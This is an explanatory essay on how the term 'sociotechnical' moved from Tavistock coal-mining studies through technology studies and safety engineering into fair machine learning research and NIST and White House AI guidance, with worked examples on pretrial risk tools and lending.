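# "Sociotechnical": how a word from coal-mining research entered AI ethics, US standards and AI safety

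## Where does the word come from, and what did it mean before AI?

A sociotechnical system is one whose results depend on both its technical parts and the people or institutions around them, so neither can be judged alone. An infusion pump that is safe on a well-staffed hospital ward may be dangerous where one nurse watches thirty patients. AI ethics researchers now use the word to argue that examining a model alone cannot show whether it is fair, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses it in its voluntary guidance on AI risk. AI safety researchers, whose field developed around making advanced models behave as intended, use it mostly when proposing to study what happens once people and institutions rely on a model.

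Researchers studying British coal mines coined the word more than seventy years ago. Historians and sociologists of technology later gave it a rather different sense, and safety engineers built their own method on a related idea. The word reached AI through several fields.

### The coal face

The Tavistock Institute of Human Relations opened in London in 1946. Its founders had developed group therapy for war-damaged soldiers and thought the same techniques might help workers stuck in narrow, repetitive jobs, as Mumford recounts in *The story of socio-technical design* (2006). Britain's newly nationalised coal mines were installing machinery without getting the expected output, and men were leaving for the factories. Absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent, according to Eric Trist's *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). Trist, a founding member of the Institute,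 studied the mines with Ken Bamforth, a former miner training as a researcher at the Institute.

Before mechanisation, a small group of miners worked a short stretch of coal from start to finish, dividing the jobs among themselves and setting their own pace. Mechanised "longwall" mining opened up much longer coal faces and spread the work over three shifts. The first shift undercut the coal with electrical machines and blasted it loose. The second shovelled it on to a conveyor and propped up the roof, and the third moved the conveyor forward and enlarged the tunnels. Each man now had one task, and supervisors became responsible for coordinating the tasks.

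Trist and Bamforth published their account of the effects in 1951, after long interviews with twenty miners and conversations with managers and trainers. Walker, Stanton and colleagues (2008) quote it at length in *A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory*. Trist and Bamforth used the term "responsible autonomy" for the way the old groups led and supervised themselves, with each man seeing the whole job through. The longwall method copied its organisation from factories, where managers can keep conditions steady. Conditions underground keep changing, often unpredictably, so Trist and Bamforth doubted that factory methods would work there.

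Interviews about one way of mining could not show that another would work better. Trist and Bamforth had a comparison but were not free to use it. Bamforth had gone back to the South Yorkshire colliery where he once worked and found miners in a new seam, the Haighmoor, running mechanised work in self-managing groups. They swapped roles and shifts with very little supervision, output was high, and absence and accidents were low. The men said they had adapted habits from the days before the machines. The regional coal board was tightening managerial control to speed up mechanisation, and feared that autonomous groups would get in the way. It stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper, so the founding text of the tradition is about the arrangement that worked badly. In a remark that Child quotes in *Mining the archives*, Trist said he had come across sociotechnical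 systems in a coal mine, where the miners were "already doing them", and he did not claim to have invented them.

Trist concluded from the Haighmoor that people can choose how to organize work around machinery. The colliery could have kept the usual one-man-one-task pattern with minor changes, but its managers and miners chose otherwise. In 1950 Trist proposed treating workplaces as "socio-technical systems" instead of purely social ones. In his view, output and job satisfaction would both depend on how well the people and the equipment fitted each other.

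The Tavistock researchers called this aim joint optimisation. According to Walker and colleagues, it rests on the claim that improving one side alone, usually the technical side, tends to create interactions that nobody designed, some of which damage performance. Mumford, who applied the approach to office computer systems, writes that analysts divided production into units of related tasks and listed the "variances", the points where what happened differed from what should have happened. They then gave the group doing the work the means to correct the variances. Mumford also treats democracy at work as one of the tradition's two core values, so the people who will use a new system help to decide what counts as a good job.

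The best-known test came from Durham in the 1950s, where Trist's group found miners running the ordinary three-shift longwall cycle as self-managing teams of 40 to 50. Trist later reported that output was 25 per cent higher than on a comparison face "similar in every respect" except work organisation, and that accidents, sickness and absence fell by half. Trist, Higgin and colleagues give detailed figures for one face of each kind in *Alternative Work Organizations*, and these are less clear-cut.

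| | Conventional face | Self-managing face |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38, in 14 separately paid groups | 41, in one group with shared pay |
| Time on work outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Shifts lost to absence, all causes | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts lost to accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Output per man-shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

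The raw gap in output is about 50 per cent, but the seams differed. The self-managing face had more coal to work (26 inches against 21) and fewer haulage interruptions, but also more stone. The researchers therefore estimated each face's potential output and compared its actual output with that. By this measure, the self-managing face did a little over a fifth better. This is close to Trist's 25 per cent, but it depends on the researchers' own estimates, and "similar in every respect" is too strong.

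Pay is the bigger problem with the comparison. On the conventional face, each group was paid by its own measure, cuttermen by the yard and fillers by the ton. Any group that had to clear up after another got extra money for it, and the group that left the mess lost nothing. A quarter of all face time was spent on work that one group had made for another. On the self-managing face, all 41 men shared one pay packet, and 42 per cent of what they could earn depended on output. These pay arrangements could explain much of the difference between the two faces. The pay agreement seems to be part of the social system, but if it is counted that way, the comparison does not show how much self-management contributed.

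The same report also includes a comparison of two adjacent self-managing faces with the same technology and pay agreement and equally qualified men. On one, the men tended to stick to a single task, while on the other they rotated freely. The rotating team came 2 to 3 percentage points closer to its estimated output and missed 8 per cent of shifts, against the other team's 10 per cent. When the work grew heavier, one-day absences doubled on the face with fixed tasks and hardly changed on the other. So organisation still seems to matter with pay held constant. The output effect is much smaller here, but neither team worked under the conventional system.

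Trist and colleagues accept that comparing one coal face of each kind can establish the direction of the result but perhaps not its size. They were also assessing their own idea. In a 1978 reappraisal in the journal *Human Relations*, John Kelly argued more broadly that writers in the tradition had underplayed how far pay incentives and harder work explained their successes. Later experiments do not settle the matter. Walker and colleagues point to three reviews covering about 200 studies. The results were overwhelmingly positive, but the reviewers warned that researchers seldom wrote up failures. Many of those projects also changed only the jobs and left the technology alone, which is hard to describe as joint optimisation.

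The National Coal Board received the Durham results in 1958 and neither disputed nor adopted them. It was closing uneconomic pits while seeking the union's support for a national pay agreement, and it wanted to avoid anything that might upset that balance. The union's national executive never replied to the report. Trist's history gives the impression that group working largely disappeared when the longwall method was introduced, surviving only in a few exceptional places. Allsop and Wray's *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* describes a more durable practice, in which miners kept a good deal of autonomy through changes in pay and machinery and lost it only when full automation brought surveillance that let managers see their work.

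In 1959 Fred Emery, an Australian colleague of Trist's, tried to reserve the word for organisations that depend directly on material equipment for their output, such as a mine or a textile mill. Organisations mainly concerned with people's values, norms or power would not qualify merely because they used some technology. A political party with a membership database, for example, would not be a sociotechnical system. A hospital is a mixed case, which Trist thought explained some of its dilemmas. Without such a limit, nearly every modern organisation qualifies, and calling one sociotechnical conveys very little. Trist did not apply the limit strictly, and in the same history he extended the word to mass media and buildings. By 2008 Walker and colleagues saw a danger that it would become a buzzword.

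### Doubts about the boundary

Joint optimisation requires matching a social system with a technical one, but the Tavistock writers did not quite agree on where to draw the line between them. Trist defined the technical system as the equipment, while Mumford also included the work structure that goes with it. In the 1980s, scholars in science and technology studies, which examines how technologies and societies shape each other, began to argue that separating the social from the technical was itself the problem.

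The historian Thomas Hughes compared the growth of electric power in Chicago, Berlin and London in *Networks of Power* (1983). Engineers in the three cities drew on much the same knowledge but built very different systems. Chicago ended up with one large utility. London, where local authorities protected their powers, still had dozens of small ones just before the First World War, running at many different voltages and frequencies.

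Hughes's account of Edison's light bulb shows the same mixture inside a single component. Edison had to compete with gas on price, and copper wire was a large part of his cost. For a given power, a high-resistance filament runs at a higher voltage and draws less current, so the copper wire can be thinner. The price of gas therefore helped determine the filament's resistance, and there is little use in classifying that decision as either economic or technical. Hughes called this a "seamless web", and counted utility companies, banks and regulatory laws as components of a power system alongside the generators.

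Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made a related argument about the bicycle in 1984. For the athletic young men who rode the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, the danger was part of the appeal, while women and older riders saw a machine that pitched people over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker called these "relevant social groups", and used "interpretive flexibility" to mean that the same object could be a different thing to each group. A dispute reaches "closure" when the groups no longer see a problem. Makers first offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration, which racing cyclists did not mind, and many of them laughed at it. When bicycles with air tyres started winning races, the racers came to value the tyre for its speed. Pinch and Bijker argued that "it worked better" cannot explain why a design won, because people were still arguing about what working better meant.

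Bruno Latour went further in a 1992 essay that is largely about a door. To get it shut after each visitor, the building's owner can put up a notice, hire a porter or fit a hydraulic closer. The closer does the porter's job but also requires visitors to push against it, which a small child or a person carrying boxes may not manage. Latour thought that sociologists who looked only at people were missing much of what keeps a society in order, and he wanted a single vocabulary for humans and objects.

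This view conflicts with the Tavistock tradition. A Tavistock researcher treats the equipment and the workforce as separate, measures how well they fit, and adjusts one or both. A reader of Hughes or Latour would first ask who drew the line between them, and the mines are a good example. The regional coal board told Trist that autonomous groups might succeed on the Haighmoor's short faces but would not be feasible on longwalls. Durham miners then worked longwalls in autonomous groups. The limit that the board had attributed to the technology was at least partly a preference about who should be in charge.

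Technology studies also have weaknesses. The political theorist Langdon Winner complained in 1993 that Pinch and Bijker's approach follows the groups that had a say in a design but loses sight of those that had none, and neglects how the finished technology affects people. The field's methods are also mostly for explaining the past. A manager who believes in joint optimisation can at least count absences, but Latour's work, though it gives a better description of the door, suggests no obvious next step. Andrew Selbst and co-authors still drew on this literature in 2019 when they criticised research on fair machine learning.

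### Accidents as failures of control

Safety engineers worried about the usual way to investigate an accident, which is to trace a chain of events back to a broken part or a mistaken operator. That method works poorly when every part did what its designers intended and the harm came from how the parts interacted. In 2004 Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a different model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she developed further in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

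An analyst using STAMP begins with safety constraints, which are conditions the system must always meet, such as that no water containing live pathogens reaches a household. The analyst then draws the hierarchy of controllers that should enforce each constraint, from the legislature and the regulator down through company management to the operator and the automatic equipment. Instructions go down the hierarchy and reports come back up. Every controller, human or machine, acts on a model of the process below it, and that model can be wrong. Leveson treats an accident as a failure to enforce a constraint somewhere in this structure, whether or not anything broke.

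One of Leveson's cases is Walkerton, a town in Ontario where contaminated tap water killed seven people and made about 2,300 ill in May 2000. Heavy rain had washed bacteria from cattle manure into a shallow well. The operators were adding too little chlorine and had recorded false readings for years. The province had left water testing to private laboratories without legally requiring them to report bad results to the health authority, so the laboratory that found the bacteria told only the town's utility. The utility's manager withheld the results, and health officials continued to believe the water was safe. Dismissing the operators would have been fair, but it would not have fixed the gap in the reporting rules.

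Leveson's companion method of hazard analysis, which some researchers now apply to AI, looks for such holes before an accident. The analyst takes each action a controller can perform and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

- The controller does not act when safety requires it: no chlorine goes into the water.
- The controller acts and creates a hazard: an operator switches on a contaminated well.
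- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order: the health authority tells people to boil their water several days after the contamination began.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long: the authority lifts the warning while the pipes are still dirty.

Leveson does not object to separating people from equipment, and the diagrams depend on it. The aim is also narrower than Tavistock's, since job satisfaction matters only where it affects safety, and a closely supervised crew is acceptable if the constraints hold. The analysis produces a list of unsafe actions and the controller responsible for each. Leveson reports that one such analysis of the US ballistic missile defence system found so many ways an inadvertent launch could happen that deployment was delayed by six months. The analysis therefore changed what people did, but finding more hazards is weaker evidence that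 the method improves safety than having fewer accidents would be. The results also depend heavily on who draws the diagram, because the analyst asks the four questions only about the controllers shown in it.

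## What did AI ethics researchers use the word to argue?

Leveson's diagrams can leave out the part that matters, and five researchers later made a similar complaint about work on fair machine learning. This branch of computer science tries to stop predictive models from disadvantaging people because of traits such as race or sex. Its researchers usually defined fairness mathematically and then built a model to satisfy the definition. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argued that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as courts or hiring, and that a model is only one part of such a system. On this view, calling a model fair on its own is a category error, which the paper named an "abstraction error".

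Programmers depend on abstraction, which means describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Selbst and colleagues accept this, but say that how much a researcher ignores determines which questions can come up. Their running example is the pretrial risk tool, which predicts whether an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a crime before trial. A judge sees the score and releases the person, sets bail or orders detention.

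"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" distinguishes three frames for studying a machine learning system. In the algorithmic frame, the researcher takes the data as given and asks only how well the model predicts, so fairness cannot be defined. In the data frame, where most work on fair machine learning happens, the researcher also questions the inputs and outputs, and may try to remove bias from the training data. The sociotechnical frame also includes the people who use the model. If a court uses it to assess defendants, for example, the researcher considers the judge's decisions and examines who ends up in jail.

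### The five traps

Selbst and colleagues describe five mistakes that follow from leaving out the social setting. The first, the framing trap, is failing to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. For example, suppose a tool recommends detaining 200 of the 1,000 defendants in each of two groups. Judges detain all of them, along with some defendants the tool would release.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
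|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tool recommends detention | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Judges detain others | 40 (5% of 800) | 120 (15% of 800) |
| Total detained | 240 (24%) | 320 (32%) |

The tool's designer could truthfully guarantee that it recommended detention at equal rates across the groups, but the court still detained a third more people from group B.

The proposed remedy is what the sociologist John Law called "heterogeneous engineering", planning for the people and the machinery together. Making a call on a mobile phone depends on batteries, network companies, regulators and technical standards. Similarly, the designer of a pretrial tool should design for judges' habits and incentives, even though nobody can engineer a judge's decision.

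Real judges do depart from the tools' recommendations. After risk assessment became mandatory in Kentucky, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, but it would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the recommendations, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). Albright found that judges there overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score, much like the judges in the invented example.

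Overrides can also help. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania who used their own judgement to narrow a racial gap in an algorithm's recommendations. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports early data from a randomised trial in which a pretrial tool had little effect on racial differences in judges' decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of this research, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A designer therefore cannot predict how judges will change the result, so someone has to measure it.

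Making a predictive model fairer by the usual standard can even make decisions less fair. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows this with a mathematical model of a person who starts with a biased belief and updates it after seeing a prediction. For example, an employer might wrongly believe that men score ten points higher than women on a maths test. If a tool that doesn't use sex as an input predicts an average of 60 for applicants with a certain education, the employer may revise both estimates but still believe in the ten-point gap, because the combined average contains no information about it. Separate averages for men and women would correct the belief.

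Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people estimated test-takers' maths scores using an average for similar people. When that average combined men and women, participants gave women lower estimates overall, although the women had scored higher. When men and women had separate averages, the difference in estimates was indistinguishable from zero. These results are preliminary. The gap seems to have arisen because participants misjudged how education relates to maths scores for each sex, not because they marked down women with the same profile as men.

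This supports a narrower claim than Selbst and colleagues make. A fairness guarantee for a model does not carry over to the decisions people make with it, but it doesn't follow that calling a model unfair is a category error. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes a study of judges that distinguishes "bias in the scores" from "bias in use", and both phrases make sense. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) sides with the view that fairness belongs to the entire system, but describes a rival proposal to use "fairness" for a model's statistical properties and "justice" for how decisions distribute goods. In the invented example, anyone trying to close the gap needs to know that the court treated the groups differently and the tool did not.

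The portability trap is to assume that a fair tool will remain fair in a new setting. Computer scientists value code that works anywhere, and the same method can predict loan defaults or reoffending. But even two courts may have different concerns about fairness. Selbst and colleagues take their remedy from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had designed for a development project in West Africa. The equipment failed because the engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator, or how they would meter and pay for the electricity. Akrich called a designer's assumptions about use a "script". Selbst and colleagues argue that designers of fair models should write down their scripts, including where the tool should not be used.

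In the formalism trap, researchers treat a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness. A well-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a commercial risk score for US courts. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed by race, and the company replied that it was equally accurate for each group. Both claims can be true. Suppose, again with invented figures, that in each of two groups, 60 per cent of the people a tool labels high-risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those it labels low-risk. The tool labels 500 of 1,000 people high-risk in the first group and 250 of 1,000 in the second. Of the 600 people in the first group who do not reoffend, 200 had the high-risk label, or 33 per cent. In the second group it is 100 of 700, or 14 per cent. People with a high-risk label are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as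 likely to get that label in the first group.

Mathematics cannot settle which comparison matters, and Selbst and colleagues doubt that any formula captures fairness. Legality often depends on how a decision was made. It is illegal to fire someone because of their race, for example, but it may be legal to fire the same person for another reason. Drawing on Pinch and Bijker's idea of relevant social groups, Selbst and colleagues recommend that researchers ask whose problem each definition of fairness solves, and give the people it will affect a say before choosing one. In court, this could mean using a model that people can understand and giving defence lawyers a formal chance to contest its scores.

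A new tool can also change the institution that adopts it, and designers who overlook this fall into the ripple effect trap. A score that measures dangerousness may lead judges to neglect other purposes of punishment, such as rehabilitation. To anticipate such effects, Selbst and colleagues recommend learning from earlier technologies. The computer scientist Rob Kling found that groups often use a new system to strengthen their existing position. When two hospitals acquired CT scanners, radiologists and technicians fought over who could run the machines and interpret the results. People also adapt to being measured. A defendant asked how many friends have been arrested, for example, has a reason to lie. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest pilot studies and "what if" scenarios, such as a newly elected government keeping people in jail with a tool meant to help release them.

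Kentucky is a good example of a ripple effect. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* explains that the state had used risk scores since 1976 and later added recommendations, so Albright could separate the effects of the two. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 50 per cent. Albright attributes this to the "cover" it gives judges, who face milder consequences for a mistake if they were following advice. Testing the tool's accuracy would not reveal this effect. A short pilot might mislead too, since judges in Virginia first changed their sentencing in response to a risk tool and later relied on it less.

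Finally, the solutionism trap is failing to see that the best solution may involve no technology. A team that starts with a model and gradually adds context never asks whether to build one at all. Selbst and colleagues suggest considering the traps in reverse order, so that this question comes first. For instance, a court that wants to detain fewer people could release those charged with non-violent crimes by default, without a risk score. Selbst and colleagues advise particular caution where people still dispute what fairness requires, or where the situation is too complex to model.

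Other researchers soon took up these ideas. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applied the five traps to other branches of AI, and *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argued that treating fairness and accuracy as a trade-off is an example of the framing trap.

### Where to draw the boundary

Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that designers cannot account for every social circumstance, and that modeling the whole network of people and things would remove the benefits of abstraction. They advise drawing a model's boundary around at least one technical element and one social element, and stating which parts the model included when claiming that a system is fair.

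The first piece of advice is weak because a designer could follow it by modelling the tool together with the appeals procedure and still miss what the judges were doing. It helps only a designer who already suspects the judges. The second is more useful. If the designer has to write that the guarantee covers recommendations but not detentions, the court knows what it still has to check.

Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, complained that researchers used "social context" and several similar phrases interchangeably without making clear what they meant. They proposed using system dynamics, a method in which the people a product affects help to draw a diagram of causes and feedback loops. Modellers then turn the diagram into equations and simulate it. In the paper's lending example, borrowers who default pass into a cloud symbol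 at the edge of the diagram, on the assumption that they have no further effect. Anyone who doubts this can ask the modellers to add what is missing and see whether the results change. This tests the model's boundary, although the answer still depends on who takes part. Jay Forrester, who invented the method, drew criticism for an early model of cities that reflected the modellers' assumptions and neglected those of residents.

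A wider boundary can also make it harder to decide what to fix. In *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, Johnson (2023) recounts how exam-monitoring software at the University of Southern California made more errors with dark-skinned students. The fault could lie in the software's data, in the expectation that every student has a quiet room, in teachers who trusted the software, or in a university that relied on large classes and little staff time. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) holds that social and technical components are "equally involved" in discrimination, which may be a fair description but doesn't help the university decide what to fix first.

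In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, the fairness researchers Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) partly defend formal methods. They agree that technology cannot remedy injustice alone, and quote the warning about solutionism with approval. But they argue that having to define things precisely can expose political choices, and that opponents can contest a definition once designers have written it down. For example, some pretrial tools predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, while the law is concerned with people who flee or turn violent. Many people miss hearings because they have no transport or are confused about the time.

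Abebe and colleagues also point out that proofs can show the limits of mathematics. Researchers have proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose scores mean the same thing in both must mislabel people in each group at different rates, unless it predicts perfectly. No realistic algorithm can therefore satisfy both sides in the COMPAS dispute. Selbst and colleagues cite the same proofs to argue that mathematics cannot settle which definition of fairness to use. The reply from Abebe and colleagues doesn't address the framing trap, but it suggests that formal definitions can start a political argument as well as end one. Abebe and colleagues also see a danger in their own approach. Showing that police facial recognition works badly for some groups may simply lead its makers to improve it, when critics object to police having it at all.

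### A list of harms

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), Shelby, Rismani and colleagues used "sociotechnical harms" to mean adverse experiences that arise from a system's technical parts together with the distribution of power in society. They reviewed the harms that computing researchers had already described and compiled a list to help product teams anticipate them.

The team found 85 papers through a database search and another 125 sources by following up citations and searching the publications of campaign groups and professional bodies. They excluded 38 that did not fit or were not available in full, leaving 172. Two researchers read these and recorded each harm, adding a new code for each new kind. They stopped looking for sources when no new kinds appeared. The team then grouped the codes in three rounds, keeping established names where it could.

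| Type of harm | Sub-types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating social groups; denying people the chance to self-identify; treating social categories as natural and fixed | Searches for names common among Black people bring up more adverts mentioning arrest |
| Allocative | Loss of opportunity; economic loss | Advertisers target housing adverts by race, so some people see fewer homes |
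| Quality-of-service | Alienation; increased labour; loss of service or benefit | Speech recognition gets 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | Loss of agency or control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violations | After leaving a controlling partner, a woman finds that a second person is connected to her car through its app |
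| Societal | Information, cultural, political and civic, socio-economic, and environmental harms | Automated accounts create a false impression that many people agree |

Some of these harms need a sociotechnical analysis more than others. A tester with a set of recordings could find the gap in speech recognition without studying how people use it. The car app may have worked exactly as its makers intended, but the harm depended on who had access to it.

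Shelby and colleagues searched for "representational harm" and "allocative harm" by name, because these terms already dominated the field, but not for the other three types. This probably contributed to their finding that researchers had reached more agreement and depth on harms such as these two, though following up citations must have reduced the bias somewhat. Their list still went beyond the harms they searched for, since their initial coding found 66 kinds of interpersonal harm and 68 kinds of societal harm, compared with 14 representational and 11 allocative.

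The researchers acknowledge that their sources were mainly academic, in English and Western in outlook, and that they missed much of what community campaigners have written. They warn that a fixed list may stop people from imagining other harms, and that nobody should use it to calculate how harmful a system is overall. Selbst and colleagues at least told designers to examine the judge, but a product team using this list gets only the kinds of harm to consider, with no guidance on how to identify, evaluate or control them.

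Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, applied the list to 76 publications about disabled people. They merged two of Shelby and colleagues' 20 sub-categories and added three, then grouped 175 instances of harm into 48 patterns under the resulting 22. One author labelled the instances, and the team did not try to reach agreement on the labels. Only 10 per cent of the instances were allocative, but the team warns against reading this as a real-world frequency because they had chosen journals and conferences that focus on individual users. They found no direct examples of environmental harm to disabled people.

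Wang and colleagues added three harms that they could not find in the original list. The first is cultural. Systems that treat disability as a defect to detect or cure lend authority to a view that many disabled people reject. This harm is the hardest of the three to test for. The second affects people who cannot check a system's output. A blind person may have to act on an image description that a sighted person could see is wrong, so the same error rate carries different risks for each. The third is the rushed adoption of assistive technology. For example, an organisation might replace human sign-language interpreters with cheap automatic translation that works less well. Testing the software would reveal its mistakes, but it would not show that Deaf people had lost their interpreters.

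## What did the word become in NIST and White House documents?

In March 2022 NIST published *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), guidance that tried to address harms that software tests miss. NIST develops measurements and standards but does not regulate AI companies, so they can ignore its advice. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues argued that organisations kept trying to remove bias by correcting data and algorithms, and neglected the people and institutions around them. They proposed a "socio-technical" approach, which also considers the values built into the data, the people who use the system and the organisation that commissions it.

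The publication, usually known as SP 1270, distinguishes three sources of bias. Statistical and computational bias can arise when the training data does not represent the population. Human bias is a systematic error in someone's thinking, such as a loan officer trusting a score because a computer produced it. Systemic bias comes from an institution's normal procedures, which can disadvantage a group even if nobody intends it. NIST drew the three as an iceberg, with statistical and computational bias above the water and human and systemic bias below, though the proportions are only illustrative.

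The sources can overlap, as in a case Schwartz and colleagues cite. A health-care algorithm used patients' past medical costs to predict how much care they would need. African Americans with poor access to care had lower past costs, so the algorithm badly underestimated their needs, and it could have done so even with accurate cost records. A data scientist could fix this by having the algorithm predict something other than cost. But someone first had to know enough about American health care to notice that low spending can mean a patient never got to a doctor.

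Schwartz and colleagues describe three areas where organisations go wrong. The first is datasets, because teams tend to use whatever data is available and adapt their question to it. Deleting race from the data may not help, since a model can often infer it from a postcode. The second is testing, because developers measure stand-ins for what they care about. A hiring model might count a long commute against applicants because long commutes predict quitting, and so penalise everyone from certain neighbourhoods.

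The third area, human factors, is where SP 1270 goes furthest beyond data. Laws and company policies often rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Schwartz and colleagues say relying on professionals in this way "is not a viable approach" in complex social settings. Doctors or judges may know little about how the system works, and they may use its apparent objectivity as cover for their own biases. People can oversee a system well only if their organisation gives them substantial support.

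SP 1270 therefore recommends many steps that a company would not take if it were only cleaning up its data. Before designing anything, the company should ask whether the problem needs AI at all, and consult the people the system might affect. It should record the value it expects the system to have in real use, and later check whether the system has it. It should assess the system's impact repeatedly, because uses change, and make sure the team being assessed does not gain undue influence over the process. After release, it should monitor the system and be prepared to withdraw it.

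These are sensible steps, but SP 1270 offers much less guidance on how to measure the social factors or decide when a system is good enough. Schwartz and colleagues call the document a first step and write that researchers still have to identify suitable measurement techniques. Schwartz told the news site FedScoop that NIST would look for "socio-technical governance practices that can eventually become a standard".

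### One item out of 72

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, released in January 2023 at the direction of Congress, describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical", meaning that "societal dynamics and human behavior" influence them. That is true of nearly all software, so the definition is broad in the way Emery tried to prevent in 1959. The framework's next sentence is more useful because it attributes risks to the interplay between the technology and how people use it, who operates it and where.

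NIST also calls the characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety, fairness and explainability, "socio-technical system attributes". If they belong to the whole system, a developer cannot establish them by examining the model alone. For example, an explanation that satisfies a data scientist may be useless to someone who has been refused a loan. Selbst and colleagues similarly claim that fairness is not a property of a model.

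The framework organises the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** the organisation sets its policies, assigns responsibilities and trains its staff.
- **Map:** it works out what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect, and then decides whether to go ahead.
- **Measure:** it tests the system before release and regularly afterwards.
- **Manage:** it decides which risks to deal with first, responds to incidents and switches the system off if necessary.

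NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides these functions into 72 subcategories, and only one, MAP 1.6, contains the word "socio-technical". The first sentence of MAP 1.6 is about gathering requirements from the relevant people, such as the requirement that the system respect its users' privacy. The second reads: "Design decisions take socio-technical implications into account to address AI risks."

Lending is a good example for MAP 1.6 because NIST (2022) chose credit decisions for the first phase of a project on socio-technical testing. Suppose a bank plans a model that scores applicants, with loan officers making the final decision. The bank learns from interviews with its officers that they never overrule a low score, because managers blame them for any loan that goes bad. Applicants tell the bank that recent immigrants have short credit histories and expect an automatic refusal. The bank then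 changes the design so that the model gives no score when the history is too short, and an officer with time to investigate decides instead. It also stops blaming officers for defaults on these loans. The interview notes, the new requirement and the changed design would together be good evidence for MAP 1.6.

A second bank could hold one meeting, record that it had "considered social impacts" and build the model exactly as planned. It could also claim to have met MAP 1.6, because the wording doesn't specify which implications count or how to take them into account.

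Several other subcategories cover parts of a sociotechnical analysis without using the word, and they are easier to check. The evidence in this table is invented.

| Subcategory | What it covers | What the bank could show |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.3 | Performance in conditions similar to real use | Results from officers using the scores on past applications |
| MEASURE 2.5 | Limits on where the results apply | A warning that the bank tested the model only on city branches |
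| MEASURE 3.3 | Ways for affected people to report problems and appeal | The share of refusals that applicants appealed, and how many officers reversed |
| MANAGE 2.1 | Alternatives that do not use AI | A comparison with the bank's existing lending rules |

A bank that did all four would learn a lot about its officers and applicants, even if nobody there knew the word "sociotechnical".

The framework is voluntary. NIST writes that the actions are not a checklist and that organisations may choose among the subcategories, so a company can skip MAP 1.6 without breaking any rule. NIST allows this because it wants the framework to suit organisations of every size and sector, whatever their resources, and to adapt as the technology develops.

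Fixed thresholds also have drawbacks, and SP 1270 contains an example. US enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of discrimination in hiring. If an employer hires half of the men who apply, the threshold for women is 40 per cent. Anyone can check this, but equal selection rates would not protect a disabled applicant who fails a badly designed test even though they could do the job with a simple adjustment.

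The argument for flexibility explains the absence of numbers better than it explains the vagueness of MAP 1.6. NIST could have recommended testing a system with the people who will operate it, and reporting how their decisions changed, without specifying an acceptable result. NIST also lets organisations set their own risk tolerance, and MEASURE 1.3 suggests consulting affected communities "as necessary" given that tolerance. In the lending example, the bank would decide how much risk to accept on behalf of the people it turns down. The framework can therefore recommend a sociotechnical analysis but cannot require one. A law or contract would have to do that, with more definite wording than MAP 1.6.

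### The Blueprint and the case for expertise

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, three months before the framework. Like the framework, it was non-binding, but it started from what the public should be able to expect and set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative.

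The Blueprint was more specific than MAP 1.6 about testing. It recommended that developers test a system in conditions close to actual use, take account of the people who operate it or review its output, and compare the results with those of the existing procedure. One possible outcome was not to deploy the system. For a pretrial risk tool, this would mean testing how judges respond to the scores and whether the court does better with the tool than without it.

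Two people connect the Blueprint with the research. The sociologist Alondra Nelson led the office as acting director for most of 2022, while it was preparing the document, and later co-wrote an article calling for a sociotechnical approach to AI safety. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, was the office's assistant director for science and justice and helped to write the Blueprint. He had also co-written the 2019 paper on abstraction traps, which advised designers to consider first whether to build anything. This overlap does not prove that the paper shaped the policy.

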